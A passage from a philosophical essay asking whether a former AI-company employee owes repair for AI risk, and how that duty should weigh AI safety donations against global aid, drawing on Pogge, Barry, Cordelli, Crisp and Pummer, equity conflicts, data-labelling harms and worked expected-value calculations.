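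On Singer's argument, donors should fund aid if it does the most good, wherever their money came from. The beneficiary-pays principle instead directs the money to the victims of the wrong that produced it. It would favour the global poor only if they are among those victims, or if donors owe them something for another reason, as the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues about the rich in general.

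The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) thinks giving of this kind can do harm by making its donors look good. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, a speech at the Oxford Union in March, she argued that effective altruism teaches the rich to look for the largest measurable return on their gifts instead of asking how they came to have so much. She was harsher about longtermism, which she said presents advanced AI as humanity's greatest project and so hides what the industry does now, including using other people's work without permission, exploiting workers in poor countries, and consuming water and energy in its data centres.

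Some circumstantial evidence supports her suspicion. Anthropic announced its fund about a month before the listing, and Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that public reactions to AI were growing more negative at the time. But the founders had made their own pledge by January, and Kaplan's story suggests an interest in charity older than the company. Timing is weak evidence of motive, and a gift can save lives even if the donor mainly wants praise.

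Crary's more important point is about who the victims are. If she is right, a grant for research on human extinction does nothing for the writer whose books a company copied or the worker it underpaid, and it lets donors choose to repay people who will never claim what they are owed. This is a serious objection to treating AI safety as the only form of repair, but it is an objection to AI safety itself only if the danger is imaginary, as Crary seems to think it largely is. A beneficiary who accepts that both kinds of wrong are real owes repair to two sets of victims, and the people in at least one of them can be identified.

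### When the money grows with the company

A donor who pays for repair in shares has a reason to want the company to grow, even though the company may be the source of the danger. If Anthropic's leaders delayed a powerful model for six months and the delay cut the share price by 10%, the founders would lose $2.8 billion from the 20% of their stake that they are keeping and $11.2 billion from the 80% they have pledged to charity. Even a founder who cared nothing for personal wealth would therefore have a reason to release the model without delay, and could honestly describe that reason as concern for the causes the money would help.

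The Public Benefit Fund strengthens this incentive. The fund began with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. After one such rise, the fund could own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much as before (7 × 1.5 ÷ 5).

Charities that hope for a share of this money have a similar conflict of interest. If a safety group expects a large gift of Anthropic stock next spring, that gift would be worth less if the group persuaded governments to stop the company from training new models. The group might not change its views, but it could easily come to see other subjects as more urgent.

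The donors also decide what counts as safety. Anthropic keeps its AI safety research inside the company, on the grounds that the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This is a poor way to make repair, even if it may be a sensible way to run a company, because work that also makes the models easier to sell may add to the danger, as RLHF may have done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Most companies try to sound normal to investors, but it is still awkward if the people who play down the danger to shareholders also decide how much to spend on reducing it.

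Anthropic's founders would keep control of the company even after giving away most of their shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder can give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to cast those votes.

### An employee's defence

In an online discussion, a critic asked an incoming Anthropic employee, who would work on how its models should behave, why he felt comfortable taking equity. The critic thought that people who judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune if they find it unsafe. A current employee who held shares replied that they hardly affected his decisions, and that he didn't notice himself thinking about them when he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. He believed his friends,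 his secure job and his wish to stay well informed biased him far more, and that the good he could do with the money was worth the remaining risk.

Another participant answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. That seems right, and it fits Bailey's experience with the DeepMind job. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word. His point about friends and status is good, but it shows that equity is one of several biases, which is hardly a reason to keep the equity.

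His stronger argument is about how much good the money can do, and its strength depends on the person's job. An engineer who maintains the billing system could give away millions, and a slight bias in her opinions about safety would harm nobody. If someone who decides whether a model is safe to release had the same bias, the harm could far outweigh the good the money would do. The argument is therefore weakest for the founders, who have the most to give and the most influence over such decisions.

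The new recruit took a middle course, planning to accept the equity for the time being and give it up later if he came to think it was distorting his judgement. He said openly that he also wanted the money for his family and his own freedom. But he would already own the shares when deciding whether they had distorted his judgement, so any distortion could affect that decision too.

### Selling, and letting others choose

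The simplest remedy is to sell the shares. A contributor who sells all of hers as soon as she is allowed to, and puts the proceeds into government bonds, no longer gains when the company speeds up. The buyer probably won't be deciding when to release a model. Selling doesn't remove the bias from decisions made before the sale, so a founder who can't sell for a year would do better to fix the dates and amounts of the sales now than to wait for a good price. Charities that receive shares should sell them promptly for the same reason.

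A donor who has sold her AI shares may still favour research that suits her old employer. To guard against this, she could give the money irrevocably to grantmakers who own no AI shares and whom she can't dismiss. Anthropic has a similar safeguard in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A panel of grantmakers would need better protection than that. It would also need some members who think the AI companies should slow down or stop, because a panel of the donor's friends could be financially independent and still share her mistakes.

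The former employee probably knows more than most of the panel about which safety work is any good, and a panel that includes her critics may waste some of the money. If she is giving out of generosity, that is a strong reason to choose the grants herself. But if she owes the money as repair, the choice usually isn't hers, just as a driver who dents someone's car doesn't usually get to pick the garage. She could still advise the panel.

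People can also refuse the gain in the first place. One person whom Anthropic invited to invest when it was worth about $1 billion says he declined because he didn't want to add to the risk or suggest that he trusted the founders to be careful enough. He suspected that the company had invited people like him partly to gain their implicit endorsement. Someone replied that his money would have made no difference. Another disagreed, arguing that early investors mattered much more than later ones, and that most of Anthropic's early talent had joined because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it. A stake bought then would have grown several hundredfold even after dilution, and he could have given all of it to AI safety. Whether he should have invested depends on how much his endorsement would have helped Anthropic, and on whether he would still have been willing to criticise the company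 with that much money at stake.

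## Debts of repair owed to the global poor

Premise (4) compares a strict duty of repair with a looser duty to help, so it assumes that people who give to global aid never harmed those they help. But if people in rich countries are partly responsible for global poverty, giving to aid can be repair too. The former employee would then owe repair to two groups, including the global poor, and the doctor would also owe repair to the global poor.

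### Pogge's argument

The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, argues that citizens of rich countries, together with the rulers of most poor ones, are harming the global poor. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rich countries largely design the rules of the world economy, including those on trade, lending and patents, and their citizens support the governments that do so.
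2. Under these rules, vast numbers of people foreseeably stay in severe poverty.
3. Small changes to the rules would prevent most of that poverty.
4. Rules that leave people's human rights unfulfilled, when other rules could reasonably fulfil them, are unjust.
5. People who impose unjust rules harm those whom the rules keep poor.

On the figures Pogge used, the poor would need about another 1% of the world's income to have secure access to basic necessities. This would reduce the rich's share from 80% to 79%.

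Singer compares a person in a rich country to a passer-by at a pond where a child is drowning. Pogge thinks she is more like someone who helped dig the pond and leave it unfenced, so she owes the poor repair as well as help. He would prefer her to repair the harm by changing international rules, but Yuan, in *Global Justice*, adapts Pogge's argument to individual donors, because reform is slow and people need help now.

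### Harmed compared with what?

Harming someone ordinarily means making them worse off, which requires a comparison. Mathias Risse, in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, considers three:

- Compared with the past, the poor have gained enormously. About 75% of people lived on less than a dollar a day in 1820, after adjusting for prices, but only a little over 20% did by about 2000. Life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years in the second half of the twentieth century.
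- Compared with a world that Europeans never colonised, nobody can tell whether the poor are better or worse off.
- Compared with an imaginary state of nature in which everyone has a fair share of resources, many people are worse off, but this doesn't show who is to blame.

Risse concludes that, as far as we can tell, the global order has benefited the poor. Pogge replies that even if the proportion of Americans enslaved in 1845 had been falling and their treatment improving, each enslaved person would still have had a full claim to freedom. This is a good reply to the comparison with the past. Pogge instead compares the present with how well off everyone would be under just rules.

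But Pogge's comparison makes it hard to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. Suppose justice requires rich countries to pay for clinics in poor ones, but they don't. People who die for lack of a clinic are worse off than they would be under just rules, but it seems more natural to say the rich countries failed to save them than that they harmed them. A tariff that shuts a poor farmer out of a market is different, because someone has put an obstacle in his way. Pogge's argument requires most global poverty to be more like the tariff case than the clinic case.

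Critics also doubt that global rules cause most poverty. Risse argues elsewhere that a country's wealth depends mainly on the quality of its own institutions. In *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis*, Finnin says Risse concludes from this that rich countries owe poor ones help with building institutions, but no further redistribution. Finnin objects that this neglects how urgent and severe the poverty is. Pogge accepts that domestic causes matter a great deal, but argues that foreign influence helps shape them. For example, oil sales can raise a poor country's average income while leaving most of its people poorer, as he thinks happened in Nigeria. The foreigners who bought the oil then share responsibility with the officials who kept the money. The example shows how outsiders can contribute to poverty, but it doesn't measure how much of it they cause.

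### Pushing the cart and removing the rock

Barry and Øverland (2012), in *The Feasible Alternatives Thesis*, examine Pogge's claim that people contribute to poverty whenever they uphold institutions that foreseeably produce more of it than a feasible alternative would. Their own account, in a later book, is narrower. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains it with the example of a cart that rolls down a hill and injures Bill. On their account, Sue does harm if she pushes the cart, allows harm if she fails to stop it, and enables harm if she takes away a rock that would have stopped it.

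They think people must sacrifice the most to protect someone they are harming, less if they enabled the harm, and less again if they only allowed it. If Sue pushed the cart or took away the rock, Bill would have been fine without her, so he has a complaint that he wouldn't have if she had only failed to stop the cart.

Barry (2019) applies this to governments in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*. A rich country that sells weapons to a dictator enables him to terrorise his people. Citizens who support punitive tariffs on poor countries' exports contribute to the resulting poverty, even though no single supporter decides the policy. Citizens who oppose such policies and give as much as they should don't contribute. Barry's argument is easier to defend than Pogge's because it identifies particular acts and the people who backed them, but it implies that many citizens owe much less repair,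 and some owe none.

Woollard thinks removing an obstacle sometimes counts as doing harm. If a boulder is rolling towards Victor and his car would stop it, someone who drives the car away harms him, because the car is his. Similarly, if a country's oil belongs to its people, a company that buys it from a dictator could be harming them by taking away something they were entitled to use to protect themselves from poverty.

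The former employee seems to have enabled the danger from AI rather than pushed the cart. Like an arms dealer supplying a weapon, she helped build something that other people may release carelessly or misuse. So if a citizen owes a debt to the victims of arms sales he supported, her debt over AI isn't obviously of a stricter kind than his.

### Debtors and choosers

In *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, Chiara Cordelli argues that rich donors have far less freedom to choose causes than they assume. If a government gave everyone the schooling and health care they are entitled to, taxpayers could do as they liked with the money they had left after tax. When a government cuts those services, the rich pay less tax and buy the services privately, while the poor go without. Cordelli thinks the rich then owe the poor reparation, partly because they benefit from the cuts. But she also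 thinks citizens can be liable for unjust policies that a legitimate democracy carries out in their name, even if they gained nothing and didn't vote for them. She concludes that much of the money the rich give away is already owed to someone, so they aren't free to choose where that money goes.

Cordelli wants donors to ignore their own identity, life history and attachments. That would rule out giving to AI safety because one finds the subject fascinating or has friends in the field, but it shouldn't stop the former employee from making amends to people she endangered. Her work at an AI company is part of her life history, but every debt arises from something in the debtor's life history. Someone who owes money to both a landlord and a dentist can't give it to a museum instead, and paying the landlord doesn't settle the dentist's bill.

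Cordelli writes about fellow citizens. Taken literally, her argument implies that an American donor should address urgent needs in America, such as primary education and maternal care, before AI safety or global aid. Yuan extends it abroad, arguing that a democracy acts for its citizens in foreign policy as it does at home. In one of Yuan's examples, an American delegation opposed an international resolution on breastfeeding in 2018 and threatened poorer countries that supported it, to the benefit of infant formula companies. If Americans are liable for a cut to a school budget, they could also be liable for the delegation's actions.

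The extension seems right for policies that hurt people abroad, but it doesn't cover every unmet need. An American child has a claim on the American government for a place at school. It is much less clear that a child in Malawi has the same claim, so a missing school there isn't an American failure in the way a missing school in Ohio is. Cordelli's argument therefore applies to poor people abroad only if a rich country has harmed them, and showing that requires the same causal evidence that Pogge and Barry need.

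### Data work

The doctor may owe these debts as much as the former employee does. The former employee could owe the poor something more if her industry is already harming them. AI companies rely on people to write and rank answers for training from human feedback, and on others to label images or screen violent material. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Mathenge, Okinyi and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies have shifted much of this work to poorer countries, particularly in Africa, where jobs are insecure and users never see the workers. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, OpenAI, Google and Meta have faced criticism over outsourced work in Kenya, while Chinese subcontractors there attract much less scrutiny.

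Workers describe serious harm. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association says some people worked a full month, weren't paid, and had nobody to report it to. A former content moderator in Nairobi told AlgorithmWatch (2026) that an outsourcing firm repeatedly put her "on the bench" for months, leaving her short of money for rent and food. The companies dispute some of this. Scale AI, which supplies training data, told AFP (2025) that it pays at least the local minimum wage, warns workers about disturbing material and offers them an anonymous hotline.

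The evidence shows more clearly that these things happen than how often they do. Much of it comes from workers' own organisations, which know the conditions well but are also campaigning to change them. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study of Africa and Asia by the German development agency GIZ, draws on consultations and earlier research. Even formal ratings depend on what a company discloses. Fairwork (2025), which scores employers on working conditions, initially gave the data company Sama no points for its sites in Kenya and Uganda. Sama then supplied more evidence. Some of the worst accounts come from social network moderators, who would need to screen violent posts even if nobody had built a chatbot. The former employee shares responsibility only for the part of this work that her company's models required.

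Low pay and unpaid work also call for different treatment. Suppose a woman in Nairobi earns $2 an hour labelling answers and could earn only $1 elsewhere. Barry would say that a company can exploit her even while making her better off, and that exploitation is a serious wrong, comparable to failing to help her. He thinks it creates a less strict duty than harming her would, though the critics he is answering count exploitation as a kind of harm. She could also be worse off if the company left. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a survey of Kenyan data workers carried out while Meta was withdrawing from the country, when workers had as much reason to worry about losing their jobs as about how bad those jobs were. But if her employer withholds a month of her wages, or the material she has to read makes her ill, she has lost something that the company or its contractor should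 restore.

The fitting remedy is back pay or medical treatment for the workers themselves, or support for an organisation that can recover their wages. Bed nets for a family in Malawi wouldn't restore what the workers lost, just as fixing Beatrice's bike wouldn't make up for breaking Abel's window. The company and its contractors owe this remedy first, and the former employee's share is probably small. If contractors withheld $2,000 from each of 10,000 workers, and 2,000 employees at the AI company shared the responsibility equally, she would owe $10,000.

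### Jobs, energy and water

AI could also hurt poor people who never worked for the industry. If a bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the centre's workers may end up much poorer. Their loss is a good reason to help them, but it doesn't by itself show that the chatbot's makers owe them repair. A baker who opens a better shop doesn't owe his rival for the customers she loses. To show that AI had made workers in poor countries worse off overall, one would also have to count the jobs it created there, including data work.

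Energy and water use are more like Miller's factory on the river. A data centre that drains a district's wells harms the people who drink from them, and its owners should give the water back or pay for another supply. Water used in Oregon takes nothing from a farmer in Malawi, but carbon emissions cross borders, and the heat and floods they contribute to fall partly on people too poor to protect themselves. Nobody can trace each victim, so giving to poor people in the places most at risk may be as close to repair as a contributor can get. Aid is a better remedy here than it is for unpaid labellers, who can be identified from a contractor's payroll.

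### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

AI also brings some measurable gains to poor countries. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Google's AI tutor in two of their four weekly lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers planned and led the lessons. After eight weeks, scores in those classes had risen by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a median pupil to the 60th percentile. By one benchmark for poorer countries, that is more than a year of typical progress.

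Google was assessing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests, which makes the result more credible. The range of plausible effects is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. The other classes carried on with ordinary lessons, so the gain may partly come from the devices, the pair work or the way teachers organised the lessons. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below.

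These gains are relevant to whether AI is good for poor countries, but they don't compensate a labeller in Nairobi who is owed a month's pay, just as rising average incomes don't compensate someone kept poor by an unjust rule. The former employee also can't claim much credit for the gains, because if she brought powerful AI forward by three days, pupils got their tutor at most about three days sooner.

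### Shared debts and extra debts

Suppose both givers owe $2 million to the global poor as citizens of a rich country. The other figures come from the middle estimate of what the former employee owes for three years of adding to the danger from AI, and from the invented example about data workers.

| Debt | Doctor | Former employee |
|---|---|---|
| To the global poor, as a citizen | $2 million | $2 million |
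| To people endangered by her work on AI | $0 | $300,000 |
| To data workers | $0 | $10,000 |

The $2 million gives both of them a strong reason to fund aid, so it can't explain why they should choose differently. Only the last two rows can. On these figures, nearly all of her extra $310,000 of debt is a reason to fund AI safety. If the danger were so small that her share of it came to only $3,000, she would owe most of her extra debt to data workers, and her history would give her more reason to pay them than to fund safety.

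The two givers could also differ in ways unrelated to AI. On Barry's account, the doctor might owe the global poor more than the other giver does, because he campaigned for tariffs that she opposed. Repair would then give him, but not her, a reason to favour aid.

Pogge's argument doesn't affect that comparison, but it changes what premise (4) can show. If aid is partly repair, the former employee can't put safety ahead of it merely because justice comes before generosity. Pogge distinguishes the duty not to harm people from what he calls an intermediate duty, to prevent harm that one would otherwise have caused. According to Yuan, he places this duty between the duty not to harm and the duty to help, which is roughly where Unruh places the poisoner's duty to warn her victim. The former employee's duty over AI seems to be intermediate in this sense. If Pogge is right that citizens of rich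 countries are harming the poor now, their duty to stop may be stricter than her duty to prevent a future catastrophe.

Yuan would still give some weight to an AI engineer's history. *Global Justice* holds that, other things being equal, people should give priority to victims whose harm they are more responsible for, and Yuan applies this principle to technology workers who know their products are harmful and keep quiet. Yuan criticises effective altruists for putting the risk of extinction ahead of present suffering. But nothing in the principle limits it to harm that has already happened, so it could give an AI engineer a reason to fund safety that it doesn't give a doctor.

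## How a duty of repair changes the ranking of causes

The former employee owes repair to the people she endangered, which gives her a reason to fund AI safety that the doctor lacks. Whether that reason should change where she gives depends on how the two causes compare without it.

Let *r* be the good a dollar does in AI safety divided by the good it does in global aid. If *r* is 2, a dollar does twice as much good in safety as in aid. A bystander who wants to do the most good funds safety when *r* is above 1 and aid when it is below 1.

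### When her history makes a difference

Suppose repair makes each dollar the former employee gives to safety count *w* times as much, until she has given *D* dollars and paid her debt. For those dollars, safety scores *w* × *r* and aid scores 1, so she should fund safety when

*r* > 1/*w*

Her history therefore changes her choice only if *r* is between 1/*w* and 1. If *r* is above 1, the doctor funds safety too. If *r* is below 1/*w*, aid does so much more good that even she should choose it.

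Suppose *w* is 3, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is $300,000, the middle estimate of her debt. Each of the first 300,000 dollars counts for 1.5 in safety and 1 in aid, so she gives $300,000 to safety and the other $9.7 million to aid. The doctor gives all of his $10 million to aid. If aid saves a life for every $5,000, he saves 2,000 people. She saves 1,940 through aid and an average of 30 through safety, so paying the debt means 30 fewer lives saved. If her debt were $45 million, the high estimate, she would give all $10 million to safety and save an average of only 1,000 people.

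The case of the poisoned teapot suggests that *w* is more than 1, but not by how much. The weight also shouldn't apply to all the benefits of safety, because she can't owe repair to people who may never exist. Suppose *r* is still 0.5, but nine-tenths of the benefit from safety goes to future generations. Only the remaining 0.05 is tripled, so safety scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, and she should fund aid. A duty of repair therefore makes the least difference to contributors who value AI safety mainly for its benefits to the far future.

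### Where *r* might lie

GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500. Nobody has a comparable figure for safety grants. In a discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), Claire Zabel gave some reasons. A line of safety research can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose much of its value after an election. Some of the studies GiveWell relies on took longer to complete than most of the safety field has existed.

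In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a student choosing a career, attempted an estimate anyway. Hazem multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe, the share of that risk that one more researcher would remove, the chance that nobody equally good would otherwise do the job, and the number of people at stake. By this estimate, an early-career researcher does as much good in a year as $5 million given to GiveWell's charities. If employing that researcher costs $100,000 a year, *r* is about 50. On more sceptical assumptions, the $5 million falls to $1 million and *r* to 10.

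Most of this value comes from people who don't exist yet. Hazem counted about 90 billion people, after allowing for other ways humanity might die out, and only eight billion of them are alive now. Someone who counts only the living would divide this value by about 11, which lowers the two values of *r* to roughly 4.4 and 0.9. At 0.9, the doctor would fund aid and the former employee would fund safety, even if *w* were only 1.2.

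The inputs are very uncertain. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, until a member pointed out that their 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% would raise *r* about thirtyfold. Hazem now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The result depends just as much on the assumption that each doubling of research effort removes 5% of the risk, which nobody has measured.

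Hazem also reduced his estimate of the value of aid by about a quarter, partly because advanced AI might soon cure malaria and save the same children anyway. But a cure in 2033 would not save a child who dies of malaria this winter, so this reason applies only to children who, without aid, would die after the cure arrived.

In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is making sure safety work helps at all, and Dickens thought the biggest omission was the chance that such work does harm. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of removing some amount of danger and a 40% chance of adding the same amount. On average it removes a fifth as much as a grant that is certain to work, so *r* falls by four-fifths. If harm is more likely than help, *r* is negative, and a duty of repair gives the former employee a stronger reason to avoid the grant than the doctor has.

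Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a $10 million safety grant would match the 2,000 lives that the doctor saves through aid if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in four million. Nobody could tell a grant that did this from one that did nothing. Many people think *r* is far above 1 because such a small reduction sounds easy to achieve. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* argued that estimates are hard enough to trust in global health, where charities can check their results, and that very high estimates for safety work deserve even more doubt. If ten people each guess at a number that none of them can check, the highest guess probably has the largest error.

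Suppose a hundred contributors' best estimates of *r* range from 0.01 to 100, with 25 in each tenfold step. The duty changes the choice of cause for only about 12 of them if *w* is 3, and for 25 if *w* is 10. The others would fund the same cause if they had never worked on AI.

### Three ways a debt could count

In the formula, repair is extra weight, which a large enough benefit to other people can overcome. Repair could instead work like an ordinary debt, which people pay before deciding what to do with the rest of their money. The former employee would then give *D* to safety however low *r* was. If *r* were 0.01, her $300,000 would save 0.6 lives on average instead of 60.

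That is hard to accept, and people usually accept it because they think justice comes before beneficence. *Social Beneficence* (Barrett 2022) argues that justice doesn't override beneficence in principle, and doesn't typically outweigh it when people are designing institutions. The second claim may not apply to one woman's debt, but the first is enough to show that being a matter of justice doesn't by itself put *D* ahead of everything else. Paying first makes the most sense when the debt is small and the creditor is easy to find. For example, a labeller in Nairobi who is owed a month's wages shouldn't have to wait while her debtor compares charities.

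The third possibility starts from the common view that people may choose among good causes. In *The Rules of Rescue*, the philosopher Theron Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons from permitting reasons, a distinction that Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, calls the backbone of the book's argument. Roughly, a requiring reason, such as the fact that an act would save a life, helps make the act obligatory. A permitting reason, such as the fact that the rescuer would lose an arm, helps make it acceptable not to act. If the doctor once worked in a clinic in Malawi, his attachment to the place might permit him to fund aid even when funding safety would do somewhat more good. A duty of repair could remove such permission from the former employee for the first *D* dollars, but not from the doctor.

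Suppose this permission runs out when one cause does more than five times as much good as the other. The three views then give these results for the former employee's first *D* dollars, if *w* is 3:

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, if he must do the most good | Safety | Aid | Aid |
| Doctor, if he may choose | Either | Either | Aid |
| Former employee, extra weight | Safety | Safety | Aid |
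| Former employee, debt first | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Former employee, less freedom to choose | Safety | Safety | Aid |

If givers may choose, the doctor's history can matter even when *r* is above 1. At *r* = 2, she must pay her debt first but may then buy malaria drugs. A weaker argument for repair is also enough here, because it only has to settle a choice that was otherwise open. Other facts can settle such choices too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan argued that institutions can turn a vague duty of charity into a definite one by telling each person whom to help. Where no institution assigns the work of making AI safe, it is reasonable to assign it to people who added to the danger.

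Extra weight fits best with the earlier cases, in which the people someone has endangered have priority over strangers, but a large enough number of strangers can outweigh them. People who believe they must always do the most good have no freedom of choice to lose, so the duty can affect what they fund only by adding weight.

### The objection from cause neutrality

Many effective altruists would say that it does nothing. One of them argued in an online essay in 2016 that offsetting one's own harms conflicts with the movement's values, for these reasons:

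- People have no principled way to decide what makes up for a harm. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could help that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever she can help most. Donors tend to settle on something like farmed animals, but the choice is arbitrary.
- Money spent on an offset can't go to a better charity. Compared with a world in which the donor gave it to the best one, the offset leaves people worse off.
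- Offsetting teaches people to think about their own conduct instead of those who suffer. Nobody in particular causes much of the world's suffering, so people who look for harms of their own making will tend to overlook diseases and other natural harms.

The vagueness matters less for AI than for milk, because a catastrophe could threaten everyone and a good safety grant could protect everyone. The essay concedes something similar about carbon, since one molecule of carbon dioxide is much like another. The worry about overlooking natural harms is also weaker when the debt has a limit. In the worked example, the former employee still gives 97% of her money to aid.

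The loss to other people is a much harder objection to answer. Thirty more people die because she fulfills her duty of repair, and their lives matter just as much as those of the people she endangered.

One reply to the essay was that offsets needn't compete with charity. Someone who has pledged a tenth of her income may spend the rest as she likes, and an offset is no worse a use of it than tipping a waiter. The essay's defenders answered that people were recommending offsets within effective altruism, where offsets did compete with charity for money and attention. The reply still suggests a good option for the former employee if she has other savings. She could pay the $300,000 from money she meant to spend on a house and give the whole $10 million to aid.

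This doesn't fully satisfy cause neutrality either. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* describes the remaining objection, that people who want to make up for harm can increase their budget for doing good but should spend all of it wherever it does the most good. On that view, the house money should go to aid as well. The post calls this a decent point but still defends offsets, partly because much harm comes from people who fail to notice how their own actions affect others.

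A better reply is that a person can accept effective altruism and still think she has a special reason to repair harm she has caused. *Effective Justice* (Crisp and Pummer 2020) reduces effective altruism to the claims that everyone has a reason to benefit others whatever their relation to them, that this reason is stronger when the benefit is greater, and that it at least sometimes outweighs all other reasons. These claims are compatible with rights and with agent-relative reasons.

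Crisp and Pummer then argue that people can promote justice more or less effectively, just as they can promote well-being. Someone who must break either two moderately serious promises or ten very serious ones has more reason to break the two. They add that promoting justice may involve putting right past wrongs, including those "in which we ourselves may be implicated". So the former employee can care about both repair and effectiveness. She should look for the grant that removes the most danger for her $300,000, not just any grant labeled "AI safety".

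Crisp and Pummer's argument doesn't show that she should choose safety over aid. They describe an impartial reason to promote justice, so the doctor has it too. They also expect that helping the world's poorest people will often do the most for justice. With $60,000, for example, a donor could pay one fairly poor American's fees at an elite university, or help Oxfam build several schools for hundreds of girls in poorer countries. Crisp and Pummer allow, however, that the duty not to steal a purse may be stricter than the duty to stop other people stealing purses. A defender of repair needs a separate argument that the duty to repair one's own wrongs is likewise stricter than the duty to repair other people's.

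A defender of cause neutrality can also ask who would have a complaint if the donor gave everything to aid. If she spent her $300,000 on reducing AI risk, it would save 30 lives on average by lowering each of eight billion people's risk of death by about one in 270 million. None of them loses much if she spends it elsewhere, whereas a child who dies of malaria loses a whole life. Someone who thinks billions of tiny complaints can add up to a serious one may still set *w* at 3. Otherwise, *w* should be close to 1, because the reason for the extra weight was the complaint of the people she endangered.

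### Doubt about the duty

Someone who finds both sides partly convincing might think there is a 30% chance that the duty exists. If it does, each safety dollar gets a weight of 3, and if it doesn't, a weight of 1. The average is

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

and *r* now has to be above 1/1.6, or 0.625, for her to choose safety. At *r* = 0.5 she should therefore give the whole $10 million to aid. She would have to be more than 50% confident in the duty before *r* = 0.5 was enough. But if *r* were 0.9, a confidence of 6% would do, so even a doubtful duty can settle a close contest.

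The calculation assumes that the two moral views measure value in the same units. This is a serious difficulty, because the choice of units can change which cause wins even when her beliefs stay the same. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and she is 60% confident that the duty exists. If we count a dollar of aid as 1 on both views, a dollar of safety is worth 1.5 with the duty and 0.5 without it. The average is 1.1, so safety wins. But if we count a dollar of safety as 1 on both views, a dollar of aid is worth about 0.67 with the duty and 2 without it. The average is 1.2, so aid wins.

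Fixing the value of aid seems more natural, because the duty is supposed to add a reason for safety without changing the value of a malaria drug. But fixing that value doesn't help with the view that people must pay their debts first whatever *r* is. If we give that view infinite weight, even a 1% chance that it is true makes the average infinite, and she has to pay in full even though she almost certainly rejects the view. Crisp and Pummer raise a related doubt about whether anyone can compare reasons from different kinds of justice. They suggest that we may still be able to ask what someone has most reason to do overall, as we do when morality conflicts with self-interest, but they leave the problem open.

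She could avoid the comparison by paying in proportion to her confidence. At 30%, she would give $90,000 to safety and the rest to aid. This is easy, but if the duty exists, she would have paid less than a third of what she owes, and if it doesn't, she would have saved, on average, nine fewer people for no reason.

### If other donors pay

Safety groups may soon have much more money. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the value of America's leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the figure at $40 billion a year, depending on two stock-market listings. If 5% of the lower figure went to safety, the field would gain $1.85 billion a year, about twelve times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. *r* would fall as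 donors funded the best projects.

The value of an extra dollar should fall more slowly for aid than for AI safety. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly. Its recipients need mobile phones, which are much easier to find than good safety researchers, and it has raised money to supply many more of them at about $15 each.

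A founder's own giving could have the same effect on *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.9 when the safety field spends $300 million a year and halves whenever that spending doubles, so that it reaches one-third at $810 million. With a weight of 3, a founder should add $510 million a year and give anything more to aid, even if the debt is many times larger than that. If debts come first, the founder should instead keep funding safety projects even as they do less and less good.

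The former employee might still owe something even if other people paid for safety. Suppose a man's dog digs up his neighbour's lawn, and the neighbour's sister pays a gardener to lay a new one. The neighbour doesn't need another lawn, but the man should pay the sister back. Similarly, if Coefficient Giving cancelled the danger the former employee had added, using money it would otherwise have given to GiveWell, she might owe Coefficient Giving. She could fairly repay it by giving the same amount to GiveWell, so her debt over AI would be a reason to fund aid.

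That works only if the other donors have removed the danger. They might fund every worthwhile project and still leave a substantial risk of catastrophe. She would then still owe repair, but no grant would provide it.

Her gift can also replace money that another donor would have given. Redwood Research, a safety group, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If she gives Redwood $300,000, Coefficient Giving could reduce its grant by the same amount and spend half of the savings on safety and half on global health. She would then have added only $150,000 to safety, and would have to give $600,000 to add the $300,000 she owes. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors split the cost of projects that several of them want to fund, makes this replacement easier to see. Splitting the cost is fair between donors, but a donor who owes repair has to count what her money adds. She could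 ask a group what it would have received without her, or fund good work that the large donors have turned down.

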